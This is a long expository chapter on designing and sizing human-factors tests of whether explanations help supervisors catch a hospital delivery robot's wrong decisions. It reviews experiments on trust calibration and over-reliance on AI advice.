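The most direct way to test reliance is to mix wrong decisions in with the system's right ones and count how many of the wrong ones the supervisor overrides. The team must know the correct answer for every case and also count how many right decisions the supervisor overrides.

Joint performance combines both kinds of mistake into one score. To calculate it, someone has to decide how many wasted minutes are as bad as one late delivery of insulin. A low score doesn't show what went wrong, but the other measures can help the team find the cause.

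Explanations also take effort to understand, which researchers often measure with the NASA Task Load Index, a set of six ratings that includes mental demand, time pressure and frustration. People usually fill it in after a session, so their ratings may not reflect a short peak in workload, such as ten seconds when two robots needed help at once. A low rating can mean that the robots' supervisor has stopped reading the explanations.

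Few teams need every instrument. *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, a commentary on the field, criticizes researchers for testing explanations against every criterion they can think of, without regard to any task. The supervisor has to choose whether to accept or override the robot's decisions, so the main measure should come from those choices.

### Why results on one measure may not carry over

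Until about 2020, many researchers tested explanations by asking people to predict an AI's answer. This is a proxy task, a simpler stand-in for the work the explanation should support. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) checked whether the results carried over to real decisions.

People looked at pictures of meals, and a simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The AI was right about 75% of the time and explained its answers by showing either four plates it identified as similar or a list of the ingredients it had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answer. In another, 65 people answered the question themselves with the AI's advice and explanations.

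| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| *Predicting the AI's answer* | | |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| *Making the decision* | | |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

A team that had run only the prediction task would have concluded that people trusted the similar plates more and predicted equally well with either display. When people made the decisions themselves, they trusted the ingredient lists more but missed more of the AI's errors when using them. A team that chose a display based on a trust questionnaire in that task would therefore have picked the one that was worse for catching errors.

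The differences in trust were small, but Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments and got the same main results. They suggest that the proxy task forces people to study the explanation, while people making a decision can save effort by skipping it. The delivery robot's supervisors might likewise learn a great deal from a display in a meeting room, then ignore it during a shift.

In a follow-up, 11 people made the real decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the similar plates, as people had in the prediction task. Talking about the explanations may have made them pay more attention. The group was small and mostly graduate students, so this is only weak evidence, but a team can easily avoid asking people to think aloud in sessions where it counts overrides.

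The experiment also shows why users' scores should be compared with the system's own accuracy. People got 46% of the answers right without the AI, 68% with its advice alone and 74% with explanations, but they would have scored about 75% by accepting every answer the AI gave.

Researchers writing on AIhub later tested three popular explanation methods with fraud analysts, and none improved the analysts' decisions. They also found such tests hard to arrange because the analysts had to take time away from their normal work. Questionnaires can still be informative. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which compared several explanation methods, ratings of a system's transparency, usability and predictability correlated with people's performance. It is hard to know whether this holds for a new display without measuring performance at least once.

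### What calibration studies could and could not measure

Studies of calibrated trust must also compare a person's trust with what the system can do. *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems* (Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller, 2023) reviewed 96 papers on attempts to improve calibration. It excluded studies that showed only that an explanation had raised trust. Even the included papers often used measures that couldn't show whether people trusted the system too much.

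- **Comparing groups.** In the most common method, researchers checked whether people trusted a reliable system more than an unreliable one. Suppose supervisors give a robot that is right 95% of the time 6 out of 7 for trust, and one that is right 70% of the time 5 out of 7. They have put the robots in the correct order, but nobody can say whether 5 is too high.
- **Correlating trust with reliability.** Suppose a robot is right 70%, 80% and then 90% of the time, and a supervisor expects 30%, 60% and 90%. The correlation is perfect, although the supervisor's first estimate is 40 points too low.
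- **Comparing behaviour with the ideal.** Researchers work out how often a person should rely on the system and count the departures. This can reveal over-reliance, but not its cause, which may be workload rather than trust. Only 18 of the papers used such a measure.

The samples also limited the conclusions. Laboratory studies had 72 participants on average, and only eight of these studies recruited experts. None of the 96 papers reported a field study, and only two came from medicine.

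Researchers now know more about what the standard trust questionnaire measures, and the Australian team has produced a three-statement version that people can answer several times during a session. Repeated ratings matter because trust changes. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people rated their trust in a decision aid after each of 40 trials, and the outcome of a trial influenced how they adjusted their trust. A questionnaire at the end would have missed those changes. The short version has no statements about distrust, though, so a team that wants to measure both trust and distrust still needs the long one.

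Measures of behaviour have also become more precise, such as Schemmer and colleagues' measures of reliance. Some testers have found participants who more closely resemble real users. *Trust in AI and Autonomous Systems*, by Mezzacappa, Cheng and colleagues, describes US Army research with more than 80 soldiers. The researchers recorded problems during a live exercise, then built a virtual experiment with the same terrain, controllers and systems.

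Appropriate trust remains hard to measure. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues, 2023) found no agreed definition of it. Even a well-validated questionnaire gives a score that can't be compared directly with a robot's success rate. Asking supervisors how often they expect the robot to be right, as suggested earlier, avoids this problem.

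### A test plan for the delivery robot

The earlier acceptance test, in which twelve supervisors judged 20 waits each, checks whether supervisors do well enough. To find out whether the explanation is the reason, the team needs to compare groups that see different displays:

| Group | Display |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Live camera picture and the robot's action |
| Placebo | The same, plus "Waiting. Robot has chosen the best option." |
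| Explanation | The same, plus "Trolley. Wait 1 min. Detour +4 min." |

Both messages are seven words long, so they take about the same time to read and are equally likely to draw attention to the robot. But only the explanation can conflict with the picture. If the robot mistakes a parked bed for a trolley, a supervisor who reads "Trolley" beside a picture of a bed has a reason to override the robot.

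The team needs both a placebo group and a group that gets no explanation. The placebo assures people that the robot has chosen well, which might make them accept more mistakes. The real explanation would then look good only because the placebo did harm. Shymanski and colleagues found that real reasons clearly reduced errors compared with the placebo, but not compared with no explanation.

Participants should be people who supervise such robots, including new staff and people who work nights. Wischnewski and colleagues advise recruiting experts when a task needs expertise, or training other participants if experts can't be recruited. The team should assign people to the three groups at random and give everyone the same training.

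Each supervisor then judges 100 recorded decisions, ten of them wrong, while other robots need attention. At 30 seconds per decision, the session takes 50 minutes. The wrong decisions should come from the robot's logs where possible, because invented errors may be too easy to spot.

Before the first session, the team should write down:

1. The main outcome, which is the share of wrong decisions that supervisors override within ten seconds.
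2. A limit on harm. For example, overrides of right decisions may not rise by more than five percentage points.
3. The other measures, such as workload and satisfaction, which can help to explain the result but can't replace it.
4. The number of participants, and the reasons for excluding anyone's data.

Without such a record, a team can measure many outcomes and report whichever one improved. If an explanation has no effect and the team tests ten independent outcomes at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one statistically significant result is about 40%.

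### How many supervisors the test needs

Suppose supervisors without an explanation override 30% of the robot's wrong decisions, as the baseline group did in the earlier example, and the team wants to detect a rise to 50%. It accepts a 5% risk of reporting a difference when there is none, and wants an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real. That 80% is the test's power. For two groups of equal size, the standard formula is:

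n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 0.3, p₂ is 0.5 and p̄ is their average, 0.4. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% power. The result is about 93 observations per group.

These observations must be independent, so the team can't simply have ten supervisors judge ten wrong decisions each, because a careful supervisor will catch most of the ten and a distracted one will miss most of them. The intraclass correlation measures how similar one person's results are. At 0, ten decisions by one supervisor provide as much information as one decision each by ten supervisors. At 1, each supervisor gets all ten right or all ten wrong, so nine of the ten add no information.

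With a correlation of 0.2, the team must multiply the number of observations by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.2 = 2.8. It needs about 260 observations per group, or 27 people with ten wrong decisions each. Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal:

| Test | People per group |
|---|---|
| As planned | 27 |
| 20 wrong decisions per person instead of 10 | 23 |
| Intraclass correlation of 0.5 | 52 |
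| Rise from 30% to 40% instead of 50% | 100 |

Doubling the number of planted errors reduces each group by only four people, because a longer session with the same person adds little information. The correlation of 0.2 is a guess, so the team should estimate it from a pilot. The team should also treat 27 as a minimum, because the calculation covers only one comparison, and the chance of showing that the explanation beats both control groups is lower than 80%.

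Three groups of 27 make 81 supervisors, more than most hospitals employ. The manufacturer could recruit across several hospitals. Alternatively, every supervisor could use all three displays in varying order, which requires fewer people because each person's results are compared with their own. But a supervisor who learns from the explanation that the robot confuses beds with trolleys will remember this when using a display without the explanation. If neither option is practical, the team can run a smaller test and report that it could have detected only a very large effect.

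The same arithmetic shows a weakness in the earlier acceptance test, which supervisors pass if they override 108 of 120 mistaken waits, or 90%. With ten mistaken waits per person and a correlation of 0.2, those 120 observations provide only as much information as about 43 independent ones. A score of exactly 90% would be compatible with a true rate from about 78% to 96%.

### What 15 users can show

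The US Food and Drug Administration's 2016 guidance on human factors recommends including at least 15 people from each distinct group of users in the final test of a medical device. Teams in other fields often borrow this number, but it is easy to misinterpret.

If 15 supervisors each face one critical situation, such as a robot stopped across the lift doors, and all respond correctly, the test rules out error rates above roughly 18% at the usual 95% confidence level, but not lower rates. If 18% of supervisors would respond incorrectly, the chance of 15 correct responses in a row would be 0.82^15, or about 5%. Ruling out error rates above 5% would take 59 supervisors without an error, and ruling out rates above 1% would take 299.

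The guidance recommends testing with 15 users to find problems with a design. It draws on research in which groups of 15 users found at least 90% of the known problems in a product. A problem that affects one user in five has a 96% chance of appearing at least once among 15 people, while one that affects one user in twenty has only a 54% chance. So 15 supervisors is a sensible number for discovering that people misread "+4 min", but too few to show that mistakes are rare or that one message works better than another.

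### Novelty, frequent errors and short sessions

Even a test with enough people may not predict what happens on the ward. Supervisors tend to read a new message because it is new, and may stop once they have seen it many times. Unfamiliarity can also hide a benefit. In the experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, a detailed display saved time only in the later missions. The team should look at how overrides change over the session, and repeat the test with the same supervisors after a few weeks of use.

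Tests usually plant errors far more often than a hospital would accept from a robot in real use. The AI in Buçinca's study was wrong 25% of the time, and Wischnewski and colleagues describe experiments with systems that were wrong 40% of the time. People who see frequent errors start looking for them, so they probably catch a larger share in a test than they would on a normal shift. Comparisons between displays may be more reliable, since every group sees the same errors, but if the control group is already suspicious, there is less room for an explanation to improve on its results.

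Testing with realistically rare errors takes a long time. If the robot gets 2% of its decisions wrong, a supervisor has to judge 500 to see ten errors, which takes more than four hours at 30 seconds per decision. One compromise is to run the main test with a 10% error rate and then plant a few errors in ordinary shifts, with a colleague ready to cancel them. Airports similarly insert images of fake weapons into X-rays of real bags.

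Short sessions also hide the effects of boredom. Buçinca's participants took about ten minutes to make their decisions, well within the half-hour that Bainbridge thought people could effectively watch a quiet display. The 50-minute session for the robot exceeds that limit, but it presents a decision every 30 seconds, so it doesn't test quiet monitoring either. To learn whether an explanation helps a supervisor at five in the morning, after two uneventful hours, the team has to plant an error under those conditions.

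## Whether explanations improve reliance: the experimental evidence

The case for explaining a robot's decisions rests on four premises: supervisors pay attention to the explanations, learn from them how the robot works, use that knowledge to tell its right decisions from its wrong ones, and act on that judgment. Few experiments test all four. Studies of vehicles and robots are closest to the supervisor's job, but most are small, and in several the machine never makes a mistake that anyone could catch. Studies of software that advises people on decisions are larger and include many software mistakes, but their participants judge one text or picture at a time and have nothing else to watch.

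### Learning from a driving coach

People can learn from a self-driving car's explanations, at least when they have nothing else to do. Kaufman, Costa and Kimani (2024, *Effects of multimodal explanations for autonomous driving on driving performance, cognitive load*) put 41 licensed drivers with no racing experience in a full-motion simulator. The participants drove a racetrack, watched an AI coach drive four laps, then drove again. The coach's explanations lasted about eight minutes and mainly taught the racing line, the fastest path around the track.

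| People | What the coach provided | Change in distance from the racing line, relative to the first group |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No explanation | – |
| 10 | Spoken instructions, such as "Move the car to the left edge of the track" | 0.3 m closer |
| 11 | Spoken instructions and spoken reasons | No significant difference |
| 10 | The line projected onto the track, and spoken reasons | 0.3 m closer |

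People who heard both instructions and reasons often found them overwhelming, because they had to work out where "the left edge" was while also taking in why it mattered. Projecting the line onto the track meant they no longer had to work out where it was. People who heard only instructions stayed closer to the line, but their top speed rose by 9 mph less than it did in the group without explanations, perhaps because they concentrated on what the coach mentioned. Similarly, a message about a trolley might draw a supervisor's attention away from a patient standing behind the trolley.

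Trust in the coach rose by 1.5 points on average, and trust in autonomous vehicles by 0.9. Neither rise differed significantly between the groups, so people may have gained trust from watching the car drive well rather than from the explanations. But with about ten people per group, the experiment could have detected only a large difference. Ninety per cent of participants called the coach helpful, so at least six of the ten people who received no explanation must have agreed.

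The experiment supports the premise that people learn from explanations, but it doesn't test whether they would catch a mistake, because the coach drove well throughout and nobody could intervene while it was driving.

### "Car is braking" and "Obstacle ahead"

In an older experiment, reported in *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo, Kwac and colleagues, 2014), 64 students drove a simulated car that braked by itself for hazards such as debris and jaywalkers. About a second before it braked, a voice told one group how the car was acting ("Car is braking"), another group why ("Obstacle ahead"), and a third group both. A fourth group heard nothing.

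Drivers who heard only "Car is braking" left their lane most often, 2.81 times on average, compared with 1.06 times for those who also heard "Obstacle ahead". Koo and colleagues suggest that announcing the action alone made drivers feel that the car was in charge, so they paid less attention to steering. "Obstacle ahead" made people rate the car more favourably, but it affected their driving only if they also heard what the car was doing. Drivers who heard both messages drove most safely but felt more anxious.

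This is limited evidence that people act on explanations. Only one of the six safety measures, lane departures, showed an effect. And because the car braked only for real hazards, drivers never had to decide whether to override it.

Timing may matter as well. Lionel Robert, a researcher at the University of Michigan, said in DBusiness' *Trust in Autonomous Cars Increases When Vehicles Explain Actions Before Executing* that explanations increased trust only when the car gave them before it acted. An increase in trust doesn't show whether people stepped in at the right moments.

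### Good driving with false explanations

People notice false explanations when they can see what is happening on the road. Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2025), in *What Did My Car Say?*, showed 232 people short videos from inside a simulated self-driving car. Each person saw nine scenes, such as a pedestrian crossing in fog, with three versions of the explanation. The first version was accurate, and might be "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road." The second gave a false reason (a cyclist), and the third also misstated the action ("Merging right"). The car drove identically and correctly in all three.

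| Average rating from 0 to 10, or share of answers | Accurate | False reason | False action and reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort in relying on the car | 4.59 | 3.48 | 2.71 |
| Would rely on the car instead of taking control | 37% | 24% | 16% |
| Satisfaction with the explanation | 6.38 | 3.13 | 2.20 |
| Confidence in the car's driving | 5.16 | 3.68 | 2.84 |

After allowing for differences between people and scenes, Kaufman and colleagues estimated that a false reason lowered confidence in the driving by 1.46 points, and that a false action together with a false reason lowered it by 2.29 points. Confidence was another 0.45 points lower if the car would have crashed by doing what it said.

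The scene also affected people's answers. For each extra point of perceived harm on a ten-point scale, the share who would rely on the car fell by about 7 percentage points, and comfort fell by 0.43 points. Each extra point of driving difficulty raised the share who would rely on the car by about 6 percentage points. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that people doubted they could do better than the car in difficult scenes. The harm and difficulty ratings had a correlation of 0.69 across only 24 scenes, so the estimates of their separate effects are uncertain.

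A false reason reduced comfort more in difficult scenes and less in harmful ones. When the car also misstated its action, neither difficulty nor harm changed the loss of comfort, perhaps because that error was serious in any scene.

It is unclear whether people were wrong to lose confidence. The car always drove well, so its performance justified relying on it. But a passenger who hears "cyclist" while looking at a pedestrian can reasonably suspect that the car has misidentified what is ahead. That suspicion is justified if the same process produces both the explanation and the driving, but in current driving models the two often come from different processes. Adding an unreliable explanation to a reliable robot could therefore lead supervisors to override good decisions.

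The size of the effect may not carry over to real rides. Every participant saw each scene with all three explanations, which made the errors easy to compare, and watching videos put no one at risk of a crash. The study also couldn't test whether accurate explanations help people notice bad driving, because the videos didn't include any.

### Robots that make mistakes

The robot in *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016) made mistakes that people could catch. In the online simulation, 160 people searched a town's buildings with the robot, which scanned each building first and declared it safe or dangerous. They then chose whether to put on protective gear, which took time. Anyone who entered a dangerous building without the gear was fatally injured, and the team had to restart its search of the town.

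Three of the six robots were always right, and the other three had a faulty camera and sometimes missed gunmen. In each group, one robot gave no explanation, one stated its confidence ("I am 78% confident about this assessment"), and one reported what its camera, microphone and weapons sensor had detected. Explanations improved team performance and raised ratings of trust and transparency.

This is the most direct support for the whole chain of premises, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The robot's confidence fell when its sensor readings conflicted, so its explanation contained a real clue to its mistakes. People also found out whether the robot had been right as soon as they entered the building, so they could learn which sensor to doubt. By contrast, the delivery robot's supervisor may never find out whether an override was necessary.

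*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) distinguishes commission errors, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, from omission errors, in which they overlook something because the system didn't flag it. Explanations often fail to address omission errors. If the delivery robot's faulty camera misses a patient, a message that appears only when the robot stops can't help, but a report of what each sensor has and hasn't found might.

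Recent robot experiments mostly study ways of influencing trust other than explanations. In *Trust in Autonomous Human–Robot Collaboration* (2026), 14 people worked with a robot whose dialogue responded to them and 10 with a less responsive one. The responsive robot scored much higher on the main trust questionnaire (67 compared with 39), but task accuracy was 66% with the responsive robot and 60% with the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The analysis left out five sessions in which communication had broken down. *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025) reports that facial expressions and sounds after a mistake made people feel better about a robot but only partly restored their belief in its reliability.

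People can also judge a robot from its results, without any explanation. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (Violette, Wu and colleagues, 2026), participants watched videos of a robot picking up and placing objects, and after each video they bet money on either the robot's next attempt or a coin toss. Their belief in its reliability fell after a failure and recovered after they saw it succeed, even though the robot didn't apologise or explain. This suggests the hospital could test a simple alternative to explanations by showing supervisors how the robot's last few decisions turned out.

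### Larger experiments with decision aids

Many studies have reported that explanations improve people's decisions. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, noticed that in those studies the AI was more accurate than the people it advised. Anything that made people accept more of the AI's advice would therefore have raised their scores, whether or not they understood the advice.

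Bansal and colleagues recruited 1,626 people for three tasks in which the AI was about as accurate as they were: judging whether beer reviews were positive, doing the same for book reviews, and answering law-school admission questions. Some participants saw only the AI's recommendation and its confidence, while others also saw an explanation, which highlighted the important words in a review or gave a short argument for an answer.

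For beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's advice and confidence reached 89%, and adding the most common type of explanation gave 88%. None of the explanations significantly improved results over advice and confidence alone in any task. Explaining the AI's top answer tended to help when it was right. When the AI was wrong, the same explanation made decisions worse for beer reviews and law questions. It made them about 5% better for book reviews, possibly because the AI's mistakes there were obvious to most people.

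Bansal and colleagues also tested adaptive explanations, which added an argument for the alternative answer when the AI's confidence was low. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not significantly improve. They still had to work out the right answer themselves, and the adaptation couldn't help when the AI was wrong but its confidence was high.

Participants' comments raise doubts about the assumption that people use explanations to check a system. In a sample of people who had seen explanations, 42% wrote that they had used them, but only 5% described using them to check the AI's reasoning, and 9% to get through the text faster. Some may have checked without mentioning it. Still, a highlighted sentence can evidently lead people to skip the rest of a review, including the part that contradicts the AI.

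A later meta-analysis, *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), also found no general benefit from explanations. It pooled 106 experiments published from January 2020 to June 2023. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference.

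Some explanations may still improve reliance despite that result. The experiments differed greatly, and there were too few to test whether explanations work with one kind of AI and fail with another. The average effect of good and bad explanations together can also be close to zero. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), discussed earlier, likewise found no clear improvement in how often people overrode wrong advice.

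Vaccaro and colleagues found that relative skill mattered much more. When people were better than the AI alone, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, adding people reduced performance by 0.54. One set of experiments used the same AI accuracy and the same interface for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
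| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust their own judgement. A hospital supervisor may be worse than the robot at estimating the length of a detour, but much better at recognising a bed or knowing that a surgical patient is on the way. Explanations seem most likely to help with decisions where the supervisor is better than the robot.

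### Why people accept wrong advice

Researchers have three main accounts of over-reliance, and each leads to different predictions and designs:

| Account | Prediction | Design for the delivery robot |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations persuade people | People accept more decisions, right and wrong, even when the explanation is empty | Show evidence against the robot's decision as well as for it |
| People skip explanations | The content matters little until something makes people think | Ask for the supervisor's own choice first, or delay the robot's message |
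| Checking costs too much | Explanations help when they make checking much easier, or when mistakes are expensive | Put the claim beside the evidence, so that an error is visible at a glance |

In two of Bansal's three tasks, explanations made people more likely to accept wrong answers, which fits the persuasion account. If people had skipped the explanations, their decisions should have stayed about the same. The form of the explanation may matter too. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier research in which misleading visual cues were often more persuasive than errors in text. When visual and written explanations conflicted, people were more likely to question the AI.

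Persuasion could also be useful when people trust a system too little. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes giving supporting explanations only when a user's trust is low. But this requires estimating trust well during use, which the CRiDiT experiment suggests is hard.

#### Making people think first

If people skip explanations, a designer can try to make them think before they accept the advice. *To Trust or to Think* (2021), a later experiment by Buçinca and colleagues, tested this with 199 people. They looked at pictures of meals and chose an ingredient to replace to reduce carbohydrates. The AI identified the main source of carbohydrates correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its advice and explanation immediately, while others used designs meant to make them think first, such as making them wait for the advice.

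| Correctly identified the ingredient to replace | No AI | Advice and explanation | Made to think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Making people think first reduced the share who accepted the AI's wrong ingredient from 64% to 48%. It had no clear effect on how often they accepted the AI's entire wrong answer, which also included a replacement ingredient (30% versus 26%). Even people who had to think first did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI.

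Across all questions, the design made almost no difference. Judging by the figures, people who had to think first got about 67% right when the AI was right, compared with 72% for the others. At least part of the improvement therefore came from rejecting more advice, whether right or wrong. This could still be worthwhile for the delivery robot, because accepting a mistaken wait usually does more harm than overriding a correct one. But asking for the supervisor's own choice on every decision would use up much of the ten seconds available, so the team might ask only when the robot is uncertain.

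#### Making the check easier

In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's answer against the likely benefit. Reading an explanation often takes about as much work as doing the task, so it doesn't make checking more attractive. They tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to find the exit from a maze. The AI suggested an exit and, for some people, highlighted the path to it. When the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall.

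- **Difficulty.** The highlighted path made no clear difference in small and medium mazes. In the largest, which had 50 squares on each side, people who saw it accepted fewer wrong exits, and their overall accuracy improved.
- **Format.** People accepted more wrong exits when the explanation was a list of directions ("left, up, right...") instead of a highlighted path. Making the error easier to see reduced over-reliance further.
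- **Reward.** Participants accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them more money.
- **Value.** People put a higher monetary value on explanations that were easier to understand, and on explanations for harder mazes.

These results show that explanations can reduce over-reliance without forcing people to stop and think. But mazes are a very favourable case, because a path through a wall proves that the AI is wrong. The word "Trolley" beside a picture of a bed is nearly as conclusive, but people can't check "Wait 1 min" against the picture, which doesn't show how long an obstacle will stay.

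The idea that people check an explanation only when it's worth the effort seems to account for the most. It explains why people skip explanations, and it fits the driving videos, in which people could easily compare "a cyclist" with the pedestrian in front of them. But it doesn't fully explain why the explanations in Bansal's study made some decisions worse. If checking isn't worth the effort, people should ignore the explanation and do about as well as before, so persuasion probably also plays a part when people can't easily see that an explanation is wrong.

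The delivery robot's test with no explanation, a placebo and a real explanation could help separate these accounts. If supervisors accept more mistaken waits with the placebo than with no explanation, its reassuring wording is probably persuading them. If the real message helps only when supervisors make their own choice first, they were probably skipping it otherwise. The team could also outline the obstacle in the camera picture and label it "Trolley". If supervisors then catch more mistakes than they do with the text beside the picture, the effort of comparing text and picture was probably part of the problem.

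### From students and crowd workers to trained operators

Attitudes and behaviour can change separately. Mehrotra and colleagues describe a 1994 study by Bauhs and Cooke in which information about an expert system helped people judge its reliability but had little effect on their willingness to take its advice. The main experiments differ in whether they measured decisions as well as attitudes, and in whether people had any mistakes to catch:

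| Experiment | Participants | Mistakes by the system | What it measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaufman and colleagues, driving coach | 41 novices in a simulator | None | Driving and attitudes |
| Koo and colleagues | 64 students in a simulator | None | Driving and attitudes |
| Kaufman and colleagues, false explanations | 232 people online, average age 24 | Only in the explanations | Attitudes and stated preferences |
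| Wang and colleagues | 160 people online | Missed gunmen, for half the robots | Decisions and attitudes |
| Bansal and colleagues | 1,626 people online | Wrong recommendations | Decisions and attitudes |
| *To Trust or to Think* | 199 people online | Wrong recommendations | Decisions and attitudes |
| Vasconcelos and colleagues | 731 people online | Wrong recommendations | Decisions and attitudes |

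None of these experiments tested trained operators supervising a real machine that makes mistakes. The simulators reproduced steering and some of the pressure of driving, so their results are a reasonable guide to how messages compete for a driver's attention. Online studies can show how people weigh evidence but are poorly suited to predicting how quickly they would take over. For example, *Blending Participatory Design and Artificial Awareness for Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) showed 206 licensed drivers images of traffic seen from inside a car and asked them to choose an action, such as taking control. The drivers needed neither skill nor a fast reaction to choose that answer.

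Trained operators might rely on a system more appropriately than these participants. *AI Knows Best?* cites research in which non-experts were more prone to over-rely on AI because they were less able to judge whether it was right. The maze experiment with different rewards also suggests that people check more when a mistake matters to them, as it would to a supervisor responsible for a delivery of insulin.

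However, a supervisor has several robots to watch and sees far fewer mistakes than the participants did, so checking takes time from other work and rarely finds anything. If people over-rely because checking takes time and effort, we would expect more over-reliance on the ward than in the laboratory, even among people who know the robot well. But experience may also make supervisors faster at recognising a bed, which would make checking easier. We can't tell from these experiments which effect is larger.

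The direction of an effect is therefore more likely to carry over than its size. Supervisors, like people solving mazes, will probably catch more errors when the explanation makes the errors visible at a glance. But if supervisors have to choose first, their acceptance of mistaken waits may not fall by the 16 percentage points found with pictures of meals.

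## Where human-factors tests fit in development

Experiments on other systems can suggest what to try, but the delivery robot's team still has to test its own explanations on its own supervisors. Each kind of test informs a different decision, so it has to happen before the team makes that decision. A development programme for the robot might look like this:

| Stage | Human-factors activity | Output | Decision it informs |
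|---|---|---|---|
| Concept | Task analysis | A list of people's decisions, with the information and time each one needs | Which decisions to leave to a person, and what to explain |
| Before the software exists | Tests of paper or simulated explanations | Messages that people misread, and questions they can't answer | What the software must calculate and record |
| Prototype | Formative tests | A list of problems and their causes | What to change in the next version |
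| Working software | Human-in-the-loop simulation | Response times, workload and missed mistakes | How many robots one supervisor can handle |
| Near-final product | Summative test | A result for each requirement | Whether to release the robot |
| In use | Field monitoring | Overrides, delays, complaints and near misses | Whether to retrain people, change the robot or repeat a test |

The international standard for human-centred design, ISO 9241-210 (2019), describes a cycle instead. A team studies the users and their surroundings, specifies what the users need, produces a design and evaluates it, then returns to whichever activity needs more work. The team can go through this cycle at every stage in the table. For instance, if a simulation shows that nurses often push the robot aside by hand, the team has to return to its task analysis, even if the software is nearly finished. But the standard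 doesn't set a pass mark or a date for any test, so the team still needs a schedule.

### Before the software exists

In a task analysis, the team watches people do the work and writes down each decision they make. For the decision "accept or override a wait", the team might note that the supervisor has ten seconds and needs to know what the obstacle is, whether anyone is about to move it, and whether the robot is in the way. The team would also learn, before anyone designs a message, that a supervisor may not be able to respond in time when the robot blocks the lift doors.

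The US Department of Defense, in its guidebook on testing autonomous systems, recommends a hazard analysis called System-Theoretic Process Analysis that builds on such a list. Analysts take each action that controls the system and consider four ways it could cause harm. For the supervisor's override, these might be:

- The supervisor doesn't override a wait behind a parked bed.
- The supervisor overrides a correct wait and sends the robot into a crowded corridor.
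- The supervisor overrides a wait after the surgical bed has already arrived.
- The supervisor takes manual control and keeps it for too long, while other robots need help.

The guidebook describes a team that applied this method to an uncrewed aircraft flown by a neural network. The aircraft had already been through its mandatory safety processes but had not begun its test flights. The team found another 50 safety-critical issues, which led to 49 changes to the test procedures. It found, for example, that some handovers between the person and the software were ambiguous. This is a single case with no comparison group, but it suggests that ordinary safety reviews can miss problems with handovers.

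The first tests of explanations need only photographs and printed cards. A tester shows a supervisor a picture of a corridor with a message under it, then asks what the robot is doing, whether to accept its decision and what else the supervisor would like to know. In what researchers call a Wizard of Oz test, a colleague in another room can imitate a live system by choosing the robot's actions and typing its messages. Nurses and visitors should try the messages too, since the Department of Defense lists contact with untrained people among the things that make human-machine teamwork harder to test.

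### A problem that is cheap to fix early

Suppose five supervisors see a photograph of a parked bed, half hidden by a door, with the message "Trolley. Wait 1 min. Detour +4 min." Four of them accept the wait. Afterwards, three say they would have looked more closely if they had known the software was unsure. In the current design, the object detector passes on only its best guess and discards its level of confidence, so no display could show it. The extra cost of fixing this depends on when the team finds out:

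| When the team finds the problem | What it has to change | Extra effort |
|---|---|---|
| Paper test | One line in the specification | 1 hour |
| Formative test | The detector's output, the planner, the log and the screen | 10 days |
| Summative test | The same, plus repeats of the driving tests and the summative test | 40 days |
| In use | The same, plus every robot, the manuals and supervisors' training | 100 days |

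These figures are invented, and engineers often overstate the general rule behind them. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies et al., 2016) examined 171 software projects and found no consistent increase in the effort needed to fix problems later. Some problems with explanations, such as the ambiguous "+4 min", are also easy to fix at almost any stage before training begins. Early tests probably save the most work when they reveal that the software has to calculate or record something new, so it makes sense to use paper tests mainly to find out what information people need and leave the exact wording until later.

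### Formative tests and simulated shifts

In a formative test, a few supervisors use a prototype while the team looks for problems. The tester can ask them to think aloud, help them when they get stuck, and change a message before the next person arrives. All of this would spoil a measurement, but the team isn't measuring anything yet. Learning that three of six supervisors read "+4 min" as the length of the whole journey is more useful than learning that the group scored 80%.

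Once the software works, real supervisors can run simulated robots for a whole shift. Spacecraft engineers use a similar progression from simple to realistic tests. Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026), in *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, describe one for AI controllers, using a neural network that controls which way a spacecraft points as their example. The controller moves through these stages:

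1. A simple simulation, then a more detailed one
2. The computer that will fly on the spacecraft, connected to a simulator
3. Real sensors and motors
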